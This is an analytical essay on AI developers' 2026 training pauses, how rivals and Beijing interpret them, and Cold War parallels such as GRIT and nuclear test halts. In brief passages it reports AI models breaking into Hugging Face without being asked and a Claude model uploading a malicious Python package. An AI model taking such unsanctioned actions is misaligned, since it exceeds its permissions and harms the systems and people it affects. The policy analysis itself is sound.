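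Anthropic was also accused of marketing when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its warning made the model look good, since a model that finds weaknesses in software is valuable to companies that need to defend themselves. Anthropic let selected partners use the model while telling everyone else how capable it was. Unlike OpenAI in 2019, however, Anthropic had paying customers who would have bought the model.

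Later events supported the warning about cyberattacks. By the end of July, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to, and on 1 September OpenAI judged that Astra had reached its own Critical level for cyberattack skill. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and had no reason to make the Mythos warning look justified. A later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which Python programmers download code, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

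The Python incident is better evidence of poor control than of exceptional skill, since uploading a harmful file is not difficult. None of these events shows that releasing Mythos Preview would have caused a disaster. OpenAI released Astra two days after rating it Critical, with added protections, so Anthropic might have been able to do something similar in April. But by the time Astra was released, the people who defend computer systems had had five more months to prepare.

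Critics made much the same accusation about GPT-2 and Mythos, and both companies probably did benefit from the publicity. But the warning about GPT-2 was mostly premature, while the one about Mythos proved fairly accurate, so anyone who had dismissed both as marketing would have been wrong about the more important one. To tell them apart, an observer had to find out what the models could do, and the companies' motives were little help with that.

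### What would separate the explanations

How a company publicizes a pause is one clue to its motives. Anthropic disclosed its August pause when most of the work had already resumed, about two weeks after saying it had no need to slow down. A company seeking praise would hardly have done it that way. OpenAI announced its September pause while it was under way but took about three weeks to disclose that it had ended. During those weeks it kept its reputation for restraint without the expense of pausing. The delay might have been an oversight, but it is what one would expect from a company managing its image.

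Restraint that continues when it hurts the company would be stronger evidence. If a competitor releases a better model in December and Anthropic still extends its delay because its security is not ready, that will be hard to explain as marketing. If the company starts in January on the first permitted day, observers will learn less, because its safeguards may be ready by then. The 14-day waiting period offers a similar test, because a company that only wanted to influence Congress could drop the wait once a law had passed or failed, while one that believed in it would keep it.

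Legislators can test for regulatory capture by offering a company a version of its own proposal that would hurt it more. Karpf complains that Anthropic wants the government to require practices the company has already adopted, which cost it little extra and give it an advantage over companies that have to catch up. Supporting such a rule is weak evidence of sincerity, much weaker than supporting one that would take away the company's own lead.

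The longer waiting period that Amodei proposes could either preserve the leading company's advantage or reduce it. He would apply it to models with "significantly greater capabilities", and a law would have to specify greater than what. If the comparison is with the company's own previous model, every frontier company has to wait when its models improve significantly, and the leader probably keeps its lead. If the comparison is with the best model anywhere, the leader has to wait each time it moves further ahead, while the companies behind it can use their new models at once and catch up.

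In September Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That sounds more like the rule that preserves the leader's position. There are respectable reasons to prefer it, since a law that penalised only the leader might hand the lead to a more careless company. But if Anthropic is still ahead when Congress drafts a bill, and asks for the version that would let its rivals catch up, the accusation of capture will be very hard to sustain.

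## How a rival government reads the gesture

American critics suspect AI companies of using restraint to shape the rules in their own favour. An official in Beijing also suspects that the rules are meant to keep China behind. Even a pause that seriously hurts a company's business can look, from abroad, like part of American competition with China.

### How Dulles explained friendly Soviet acts

The best-known study of this kind of suspicion is Holsti's (1962) *The belief system and national images*, which examines John Foster Dulles. Holsti assumed that leaders act on their image of another country, which may be inaccurate. He collected more than 400 of Dulles's speeches, press conferences and other public statements from 1953 to 1959, and picked out about 3,500 remarks in which Dulles judged the Soviet Union. He scored them on four scales: whether Soviet policy was hostile or friendly, whether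 the country was strong or weak, whether its policies were succeeding or failing, and whether it was good or bad overall.

Dulles's overall opinion of the Soviet Union hardly changed when he saw its policy as less hostile, which suggests that he didn't take friendlier conduct as a sign of better intentions. He tended at those times to see the country as weaker and less successful, as though it behaved well only when it had to. In May 1956, for example, the Soviet government announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. Dulles suggested that it needed the workers, and told reporters he would rather have the men standing guard than making atomic bombs.

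People who hold what political psychologists call an inherent bad faith model presume that the other state is implacably hostile and dismiss signs to the contrary as propaganda ploys or weakness, according to WordDisk's *Inherent bad faith model*.

Suspicion of a rival's motives for each sacrifice is a bigger obstacle than low initial trust. An observer who starts out only 5% confident that a rival is sincere can still be persuaded by two sacrifices that opportunists seldom make. But if the observer can nearly always find a selfish explanation, and so thinks a sincere rival is only 1.2 times as likely as an opportunist to make each sacrifice, it takes 17 sacrifices to raise the observer's confidence above 50%. If the observer thinks sincere and opportunistic rivals are equally likely to make them, no number of sacrifices is enough.

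Holsti's evidence is public statements, and Dulles had reason to sound more certain in public than he was, because he had allies to hold together and defence budgets to justify. Ullrich, in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, finds that Dulles and Eisenhower revised their view of the Soviet Union, but not until 1956, three years after Stalin's death. A government can also change its policy in response to a gesture without thinking better of the rival who made it. By April 1958, for example, Dulles was recommending a test halt for reasons that had little to do with Soviet sincerity.

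In *Getting Your Message Across*, Bowen (2021) examined nine Soviet attempts to reassure Washington during the Cold War and judged that American officials assessed five correctly and four incorrectly. Three of the four mistakes date from 1955 and 1956, including the assessment of the troop cut that Dulles mocked. Officials judged a similar cut correctly in 1960, after Dulles had died.

Bowen's explanation for the difference, which does not depend on Dulles, is that American officials believed a Soviet leader who visibly risked his own political position, for instance by going against his generals, and doubted one who did not. A country can make a sacrifice without its leader giving up anything, because ordinary people bear it. Bowen does not cover the 1958 test halt, but the theory gives one more reason why it convinced so few people. The Soviet parliament cheered when Gromyko announced it,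 so Khrushchev did not seem to be risking his position.

### The same plan with a different author

Reactive devaluation is the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) describes a 1986 survey by Ross, Constance Stillinger and other psychologists. They stopped passers-by in the San Francisco area and described a plan to halve American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons immediately and eliminate the rest over about fifteen years. The plan was Gorbachev's, but they told some people it came from President Reagan and others that it came from unnamed policy analysts.

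When people thought the plan was Reagan's, 90% said that it favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly. The figure was 80% when they thought it came from the analysts and 44% when they thought it was Gorbachev's. If the analysts are the neutral case, Reagan's name added 10 percentage points and Gorbachev's took away 36, so distrust of the adversary affected the answers much more than loyalty to the president did. The respondents were pedestrians with no special knowledge of arms control, and officials who had read the details might have been less influenced by who proposed the plan.

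People may also devalue an offer simply because someone has made it. Ross describes Stanford students who wanted the university to sell its shares in companies doing business in South Africa. When they heard the university was about to adopt one of two compromise plans, they tended to rate the other as the bigger concession. A rival government could similarly spend months demanding a pause and then consider it trivial once it was announced.

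The effect also appears among people living through a conflict. *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) reports three studies run in Israel. In the first, Israeli Jews judged a real Israeli peace plan less favourably when they thought Palestinians had written it. In the second, Jewish and Arab Israelis both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they believed it came from the other side.

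The second study also included a proposal attributed to Israel's own government, which was then dovish. Arab participants and Jewish hawks both thought it bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish doves did not. The hawks treated their own government much as they would have treated an enemy. The third study examined whether people interpret a plan's terms differently depending on who they think wrote it. This matters for AI pauses because the companies' statements leave much open to interpretation.

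### When distrust is reasonable

A reader can learn something about a proposal from who wrote it. Even someone who understands little about missiles can infer that Gorbachev expects his plan to benefit the Soviet Union. Both countries might gain, but his expectation is a fair reason for the United States to examine the terms more closely.

A rival government can also treat an adversary's record as evidence of what a gesture means. The Soviet Union withdrew its troops from Austria in 1955 but sent others into Budapest the following year. It halted nuclear tests in March 1958 and resumed them six months later. An American who had dismissed both gestures as tactical could have cited Budapest and the resumed tests as support. In an article on misperception, Jervis argued that fitting new information into an existing picture is often sensible. He also thought that people find contrary evidence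 easier to explain away when it reaches them bit by bit. The world learned of the AI companies' pauses bit by bit between July and November 2026, with a two-week pause in one kind of training, an eleven-day pause in another, and a six-week delay.

The experiments suggest that one can tell reasonable distrust from reactive devaluation by imagining the same proposal from a different author. If an objection would still make sense, it is about the proposal rather than its author. Chinese officials and analysts raised objections of both kinds in September 2026.

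### What Beijing was answering

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September, and Chinese responses began two days later. An editorial in the state-run *Global Times* said the essay might look like a rational statement about safety but was really a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China. According to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), the editorial said the true agenda was "to curb China's AI development" and exclude the country from global AI governance.

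The Foreign Ministry was more restrained. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that all parties should promote open and inclusive AI development and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance, but he did not reject slowing down. According to Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), he was replying to a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American security. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reported his words as an answer to Amodei's support for restrictions on chip sales.

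Chinese commentators were responding to a call for a slowdown, since no one had offered China a halt. Amodei wrote in the essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and the call committed Anthropic only to admitting outside evaluators. The commentators' scorn in September is therefore weak evidence of how they would receive a real pause.

The government's public response may not show what it believed. US and Chinese officials planned to discuss frontier AI risks that month, and Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping on 24 September. A government about to negotiate has a reason to talk down the other side's offer. In 1958, the US government publicly called the Soviet halt to nuclear testing propaganda while its officials argued in private about how to match it.

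### Restraint and export controls in one essay

The most substantial Chinese objection was to what Amodei asked for alongside the slowdown. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wanted Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. He also wanted stronger measures against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) reports that he said democratic countries should slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead over China.

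Suppose, with invented figures, that American companies are nine months ahead. Over the next year they slow down and make only as much progress as they would normally make in nine months. If Chinese companies make a full twelve months' worth, the American lead shrinks to six months. But if tighter chip controls hold the Chinese companies to six months' worth, the lead grows to twelve months, even though the American companies slowed down as promised.

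Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the *Global Times* that Amodei accepts that pacing AI will eventually require China's cooperation, but still advocates restrictions on chips, computing power and models to slow China down.

Amodei replies that controls would make an American slowdown possible. Without them, the American lead in the example shrinks by three months a year and is gone after three years, and a company that expects to be overtaken will not slow down for long. That is a good reason for Americans to want both the controls and the slowdown, but it gives Beijing no reason to welcome either. Khrushchev's halt would have been far easier to dismiss if he had also asked the world to stop selling uranium to the United States.

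Washington would raise the same objection if a Chinese executive wrote an essay calling for slower AI and urging Beijing to cut off the rare earths that American industry needs. The essay's logic was also visible to readers outside China. In June, The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* had used the same phrase about an earlier essay by Amodei, which described cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that walled themselves off with export controls. Chinese readers did not have to infer a hidden motive, because Anthropic itself argues that democracies must lead in AI and should decide "not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up" (the Chinese Communist Party).

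### Computing contracts

Chinese analysts also pointed to the companies' spending. *GT Economic Investigates* listed Anthropic's recent commitments: $35 billion to the cloud company Lambda, $45 billion to another, Nscale, about $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX, and more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years. It also noted that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra just before endorsing the slowdown. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, thought the talk of safety would let Anthropic present slower revenue growth as responsible leadership when it sold shares.

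An observer could make this objection to a company of any nationality. The purchases make a promise to slow down less credible, since a company that owns the chips can speed up again whenever it likes. They are weaker evidence of what the company is doing now, because Anthropic can use the same data centres to serve customers or test the safety of its models. It is also hard to infer its pace over the next year from ten-year contracts.

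Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi (2026) in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published on 16 September, that "No company will actually slow down" and that American companies wanted others to slow down while they kept running. OpenAI halted some training four days later, and Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run in November. Ma was wrong if any pause counts, but Lifland estimates that the November delay does very little to hold back dangerous capabilities, which puts Ma closer to the truth than the headlines about pauses suggest.

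### The speaker's nationality

Other objections had less to do with Amodei's proposals. Qi argued that Americans were trying to contain China whether they wanted to slow AI down or refused to. Among those who refused was Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, who said the country could not have a moratorium without losing its edge. Trump said he wanted the United States to keep its lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins".

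The analysts had some grounds for this reading, since Amodei and Trump both said openly that they wanted America to stay ahead. But if analysts take both a call to slow down and a refusal to slow down as signs of a wish to contain China, they can't use either to judge whether that wish exists, and nothing an American says could reassure them.

The explanations also resemble the ones Holsti found in Dulles. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, attributed the slowdown to weakness, calling it a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. Liang Huaixin, a researcher at a Beijing university, saw the demands as a tactic that exposed a wish to preserve America's advantage and remove obstacles to its companies' expansion. Several analysts also alleged regulatory capture, as American critics do.

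Nearly all of these analysts were speaking to one state-run newspaper, whose reporters chose whom to interview, so their views are a poor guide to Chinese opinion as a whole. Some also left room for cooperation. Xin Qiang, of Fudan University's Center for American Studies, told Chen that a winner-takes-all approach would leave the major powers without basic coordination and safeguards. He objected to using governance to lock in an advantage, which doesn't rule out other forms of governance.

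### Chinese coverage of the November delay

At least one Chinese business outlet, Yicai, treated Anthropic's November delay as ordinary corporate news. *Anthropic将下一代AI模型预训练推迟至明年1月* (樊, 2026), a short report published on 1 December, gave the length of the delay, its stated purpose and the 14-day waiting period, and noted that the Democrats had just won back Congress. The report contains no accusation against Anthropic.

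The difference from September could mean that Chinese readers find a pause less objectionable than a call for one. It could also reflect who was writing, since financial reporters do not usually write editorials about hegemony. 樊 left out a sentence from Amodei's same November essay that the *Global Times* would have found useful: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Even Anthropic's real pause therefore came to Beijing with a statement about keeping China behind.

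The Chinese government was still responding to Amodei's ideas on 8 December, when The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) reported its answer to his remarks about a global, verifiable pause that would include China. Such a pause would meet part of Xiang's objection by holding both countries back at once, but only if the chip controls were lifted too.

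### Whether a real pause would signal seriousness

The AI Futures Project takes nearly the opposite view from the analysts in the *Global Times*. In the project's response to Amodei's November essay, Lifland argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States cannot get enough time on its own.

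A national pause on AI research would be harder for a rival government to dismiss than anything the companies have done so far, because the country that paused would be letting its rival catch up. A company that delays one pretraining run can continue its research. If the United States paused, Ma could no longer say that Americans wanted others to slow down while they kept going.

Beijing would also learn something from a pause without having to trust the United States. A rival can doubt that Americans mean well and still conclude that they are frightened, because a country in the lead would be unlikely to give up its advantage unless it believed the danger was real. Chinese officials who came to share that fear would have their own reasons to slow down, even if they dismissed American claims of good intentions.

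At least two difficulties remain. One is that a suspicious reader can still attribute the pause to weakness, and suppose that the Americans had run out of money or data. The other is Lifland's fallback plan. If negotiations fail and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race to superintelligence, Lifland wants the United States to resume as slowly as it can without losing, while trying to slow China down. This gives Beijing a reason to negotiate, but Chinese officials can also see from the plan that measures against China will follow if the talks break down, so an opponent of the plan in Beijing could call the pause an ultimatum.

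Who pauses also matters. Stan remarked that Beijing had treated a chief executive's personal essay as though it were White House policy. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, justified this by saying that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe AI as a technology that settles national security. Still, a Chinese official who hears Anthropic promise restraint and the president promise victory will probably give more weight to the president, who can overrule the company.

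According to Bowen's theory, Beijing would be most likely to believe an American leader who paused AI against the wishes of powerful supporters. Trump would have taken that kind of risk if he had ordered a halt in September, days after saying that he wanted to win. Amodei risked less with his essay. Its support for export controls protected him in Washington from the charge of handing the race to China, but it also made the essay harder for Beijing to believe.

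Governments that do not trust each other can start with smaller steps. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government use its existing AI dialogue with China to draw up joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways of verifying them. A hotline for AI incidents requires even less trust. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, though neither trusted the other's intentions. If an American model broke into Chinese computers the way OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, a prompt call might keep Beijing from mistaking an accident for an attack. But a hotline helps after an accident has happened, and it does not show that anyone has slowed AI development.

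### How Washington might read a Chinese pause

If China had moved first and Xi had announced that Chinese companies would stop training frontier models for six months, American officials could have interpreted the announcement through their existing view of China. In written testimony for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Chhabra (2025) took Xi's remarks on AI to the Chinese leadership to mean that the party "knows where it is behind" and is mobilising vast resources to catch up with the United States and surpass it. He may well be right, but someone who sees China's awareness of its weaknesses as a sign of ambition could easily see a pause as a chance to regroup.

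If China announced a six-month pause in AI training, newspapers would probably carry three explanations within a day: that China had run short of chips, that it wanted Washington to lift the export controls, and that secret training was continuing in state data centres. None would be foolish. Anthropic says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, so a shortage in China is plausible, and a Chinese government would very likely ask for the controls to end. But American officials would be engaging in reactive devaluation if they accepted an unverified six-week pause by Anthropic as restraint and dismissed an unverified six-month pause by China as a trick.

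Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, which would make a pause easier to judge because outsiders can download each new model and measure how much it has improved. *GT Economic Investigates* reported that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, more than American ones. If the releases stopped, outsiders would notice, and developers around the world would begin switching to other models, a real loss for the Chinese companies. However, Washington could not tell from the halt in releases whether the companies had stopped training or had only stopped publishing.

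The government's power over Chinese companies would also make a pause more credible in one way and less credible in another. Xi could order all of them to stop at once, which no American executive can do, and so remove the worry that a domestic competitor would carry on. But he could just as easily exempt a military laboratory and forbid anyone to mention it. An American official could check for such exemptions by asking China to admit embedded evaluators, much as Eisenhower's advisers in 1958 wanted to make the Soviets accept or refuse inspectors in public. China would almost certainly ask to send its own evaluators to Anthropic and OpenAI in return.

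## When a pause puts pressure on others to match it

A rival doesn't have to trust the party that paused in order to pause too. It may stop because the first pause reassured it that it won't suffer for holding back, or because its own voters, allies or employees insist, whatever it thinks of the other side. It may also have wanted to stop already and needed someone else to go first.

To reassure a rival, a pause must involve a real sacrifice and the rival must be able to check it. A pause can pressure a rival if it has an audience the rival can't ignore, even while the rival's officials still call it propaganda, as the Americans did in 1958. A rival that already wants to stop needs very little persuasion, but then the pause may get credit for a decision the rival would have made anyway.

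### Osgood's rules for going first

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a plan for one side to show restraint first. He compared the arms race to two men on a seesaw balanced over a drop. Whenever one steps outward, the other has to do the same. Neither can run to the middle without tipping the board, but one can take a small step inward and wait for the other to restore the balance.

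The plan became known as GRIT, for graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction. Its main rules for a country taking such steps were:

- keep enough weapons to retaliate, so that an unanswered step is not a disaster;
- announce each step beforehand, as part of a policy of reducing tension, and invite the other side to respond in some way of its own choosing;
- carry out the step on schedule, whether or not the other side has promised anything;
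- choose steps that are easy to check and hard to misread;
- vary the steps, and continue for some time even without a response;
- take bigger risks only as the other side responds.

Osgood expected an adversary to dismiss the early steps as tricks, which is why he wanted a series of them. By his rules, the Soviet halt of 1958 was a good opening move because it was clear and public, and it came with an invitation to reciprocate. But Khrushchev abandoned it after six months.

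### Kennedy's promise of June 1963

On 10 June 1963, President Kennedy said in a speech at American University in Washington that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Soviet press printed the speech in full. On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on the text by 25 July, and their governments signed it on 5 August.

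The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) that this was close to a real-life trial of ideas like Osgood's. He traced a series of small exchanges. For example, the Soviet Union dropped its objection to sending United Nations observers to Yemen, and the United States dropped its objection to giving Hungary's delegation full status at the UN.

The main objection is that the treaty had other causes. Before Kennedy spoke, Khrushchev had already agreed to hold test-ban talks in Moscow, and Kennedy announced them in the same speech. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the previous October, and the Soviet Union was quarrelling with China. The United States and the Soviet Union had also finished large series of open-air tests in 1962 and could go on testing underground, so Kennedy gave up little by making his promise, and the treaty did not require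 either side to end its programme.

The timing gives Etzioni some support. In *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*, a study for the US government's arms control agency, Clemens and Griffiths (1965) report that Soviet propaganda hardened from March to May 1963, was restrained from June to October, and then stiffened again. If the missile crisis had been enough to change Moscow's attitude, its propaganda probably would not have hardened that spring. But governments tend to moderate their language before negotiations, so the talks could explain the change in June just as well as the speech does.

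Kennedy's promise probably made an agreement quicker to reach and easier to present at home. It is weaker evidence that a gesture can persuade a government to stop something it wants to continue.

### Gorbachev's halt of 1985 to 1987

Gorbachev's halt is a harder case, because President Reagan wanted to continue testing. It began on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. Gorbachev invited the United States to join, extended the halt several times when it did not, and let American scientists set up seismometers in Kazakhstan. The United States carried out more than twenty nuclear tests before the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

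The Reagan administration argued that the Soviet Union had stopped testing after finishing a series, and that the United States needed to test as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its security. A halt would also have interrupted the administration's development of new warheads and its research on anti-missile lasers powered by nuclear explosions.

The halt did create some pressure inside the United States. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop all but the smallest American tests for a year if the Soviet Union also refrained. The House dropped the measure in October, just before Reagan met Gorbachev at Reykjavik, to avoid weakening the president's position in the negotiations.

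Gorbachev followed Osgood's rules more closely than Kennedy had. He stopped testing for a year and a half without a response, whereas Kennedy's promise would have lapsed as soon as another country tested in the atmosphere. Yet only Kennedy's promise led quickly to an agreement, so what the rival was already willing to give up seems to have mattered more than how closely the first side followed the rules.

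The public also had less to fear from nuclear tests in 1985. American and Soviet tests had been underground since 1963, so they no longer spread much fallout over other countries. The British and West German governments did not press Washington to stop, and Britain was testing its own bombs in Nevada. Dulles had worried in 1958 about losing Japan, Germany and Britain, but Reagan had no comparable reason to worry.

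Gorbachev tried again in October 1991, with a one-year halt to nuclear testing. This time Congress passed a nine-month American halt the next year, and the first President Bush reluctantly signed it. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and far fewer Americans thought their country needed new warheads.

### When a rival gets its own terms

A government's speeches are a poor guide to whether it is waiting for an opportunity to stop. On 10 May 1955, the Soviet Union accepted the Western position on the size of armed forces, the timing of nuclear disarmament, and a single control organisation. It also became the first great power to propose a nuclear test ban. According to Clemens and Griffiths, the French delegate said the offer looked "too good to be true", and the American delegate was gratified that Moscow had largely accepted Western ideas.

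In September the American delegate announced a "reservation" on all the positions his government had taken before that summer's Geneva summit. Washington had some reason for caution, since the two sides still disagreed about inspection and Moscow had said that a country could hide bombs from inspectors. Still, the United States could not be relied on to accept its own proposals. It is similarly uncertain whether AI companies that say they would slow down if the others did would actually do so.

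### The employees' open letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It says the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and warns that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It adds that society may need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

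The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. It does not ask anyone to pause, so it is weaker than many headlines implied. Early copies carried 1,171 names, and Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, later reported 1,324.

The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Nolan reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, as companies, endorsed the statement within hours.

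One signer, John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, valued the letter for establishing "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Before the letter, researchers at each company might have privately wanted a slowdown but assumed that nobody at the other companies did. Afterward, they knew that many of their competitors agreed with them, and the competitors knew that they knew.

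That could help companies that are each waiting for the others. But few of the signers could stop a training run, and some of their employers disagreed with them. Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed in July, and in September Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly opposed a coordinated slowdown.

### Whether Anthropic matched OpenAI

In the summer's two pauses, one company appeared to be following the other. Nolan reported that some people in the industry also saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, asked on X whether they were a "Pacing the frontier success story".

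The dates make both explanations doubtful. OpenAI first restricted its models immediately after the Hugging Face breach, which it disclosed on 21 July, a week before the letter. Anthropic stopped some training after incidents with its own models, and on 14 August it was still arguing that its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed its safeguards. Each company had its own reason to stop, and the reasons were similar because the companies train and test their models in similar ways.

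Anthropic may have matched OpenAI's disclosure. It described its pause about two weeks after OpenAI published a full account of its own. Nolan thought the two companies seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers. If so, OpenAI's announcement put pressure on Anthropic to talk about restraint, which is easier than exercising it.

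OpenAI was also under pressure from its own staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left the company without a pause. OpenAI's heads of ethics and safety systems had both recently left. Researchers are hard to replace and can move to a competitor, so they have influence over AI companies that ordinary customers lack.

The clearest example of matching in 2026 began in September, when Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators. Altman promised to do the same, and OpenAI partly kept that promise in November. Amodei's step was the kind Osgood recommended, since it was specific, public and fairly easy to check. It also required much less sacrifice to copy than a halt in training would.

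### Nine hours on 12 September

Amodei published the essay containing that commitment at 10 a.m., Washington time, on Saturday 12 September. An hour later Musk, whose company SpaceXAI was formerly called xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". He had not joined earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12:30, and at 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the essay pointed towards the right path but the details needed work, according to Berkowitz.

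The agreement among rivals was remarkable, but what they endorsed was vague. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that AI progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". An outsider cannot measure that slowdown, because nobody knows how fast progress would otherwise have been.

Zuckerberg did not join them. He said that each company had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and could act without the others. Later that month he said AI companies could pause development over safety concerns, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026), so he objected to coordination rather than to every pause. Jensen Huang thought market forces were enough. He is the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips that companies would need less urgently during a slowdown.

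### Who stopped afterwards

Of the companies whose leaders spoke up on 12 September, only OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have halted or delayed training for safety reasons. Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the leading Chinese laboratories do not appear to have announced anything similar. One of them could have paused without saying so, but a secret pause would not pressure others to do the same.

Google is the most informative case because Hassabis had called for something stronger than the letter did. In July he proposed an American watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate a slowdown, as Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported. But in August he stopped running Google DeepMind and became its chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu was in charge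 of the division by the time Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay.

On 23 September, eleven days after the endorsements, Kavukcuoglu said that Google's next flagship model, Gemini 4, was nearing release. 田 (2026), in *轮到谷歌踩油门了！Gemini 4泄漏、TPU上天、工程师因「太快」辞职*, reports that he wanted the team to learn as fast as possible. Google was also building safeguards and tests for the model, which is cautious but hardly a slowdown.

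A week later, Google announced that it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The decision paused general release, but it doesn't show that training stopped.

Google had released nothing at this level over the summer, when its planned Gemini 3.5 Pro missed release dates in June and July. Fortune (2026) attributed the delays to stalled models and staff burnout, though someone who knew only the release dates might have taken them for restraint. Fortune also reported that Google had fallen behind the leading American models in intelligence and coding. A company that is behind has an unusually good reason to keep going while its competitors hold back.

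### When matching pays

In July, Axios described the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be safer if everyone slowed down but any company that slowed alone would risk defeat. That description fits some companies, but others may be in a more hopeful situation.

In an example with invented payoffs, two companies are about equally advanced. Each company that keeps training adds a danger that lowers both companies' payoffs by 3. A company that pauses while the other trains loses another 5 by falling behind. A company that trains while the other pauses gains a lead, which adds 2 to its payoff if it is cautious and 4 if it is ambitious.

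| The company's choice | If the other company pauses | If the other company keeps training |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −8 |
| Keep training (cautious company) | −1 | −6 |
| Keep training (ambitious company) | +1 | −6 |

Both kinds of company would prefer that everyone pause than that nobody does, and neither will pause while the other trains. Both could sincerely sign the employees' letter or endorse Amodei's essay. But once the other company has paused, the cautious one does better by pausing too, while the ambitious one does better by continuing to train. In this example, a company matches a pause if the danger from its own training outweighs, for that company, the benefit of the lead it would gain.

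Only the ambitious company is in a prisoner's dilemma. The cautious one mainly needs to know that the other has really stopped. With these figures, it should pause only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other has stopped, so an unverified announcement may not be enough even for a company that wants to match the pause.

Pressure makes racing ahead less attractive. If training while its competitor paused would lead to resignations, lost customers or stricter laws that lowered the ambitious company's payoff by 2, from +1 to −1, the company would pause too.

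Fear can have the same effect without any pressure or trust. If the danger from each company's training rose from 3 to 6, each would stop training regardless of what the other did. Something like this may have happened for a few weeks in the summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped the training that had come to look most dangerous.

The table leaves out two features of the real race that make matching less likely. First, there are more than two companies, and a third that keeps training can overtake two that pause. Second, some companies are already ahead of others. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, notes the criticism that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could freeze their lead in place. A pause by everyone is therefore worth less than 0 to a company that is behind, but it could use a pause by the leaders alone to catch up.

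### Refusals in Washington

The US government could have made racing ahead less attractive, but its leaders declined to. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, President Trump blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said he wanted to keep America's lead over China. The next day he wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*.

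House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium because, he said, "China will overlap us". NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported that he told CNN the country would lose the race if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, and that he would rather have the companies take the lead in making AI safer.

In the table's terms, Johnson assumes that China will keep training no matter what the United States does. If he is right, the United States would lose ground by pausing and would only partly reduce the danger. But nobody had offered China a pause that it could match, so his assumption was untested.

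Sacks dared the companies to slow down, telling them to "go ahead" if their unreleased models were frightening enough and to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. This leaves them free to pause but removes most of the pressure on their competitors, who can treat the pause as a private business decision that doesn't concern them.

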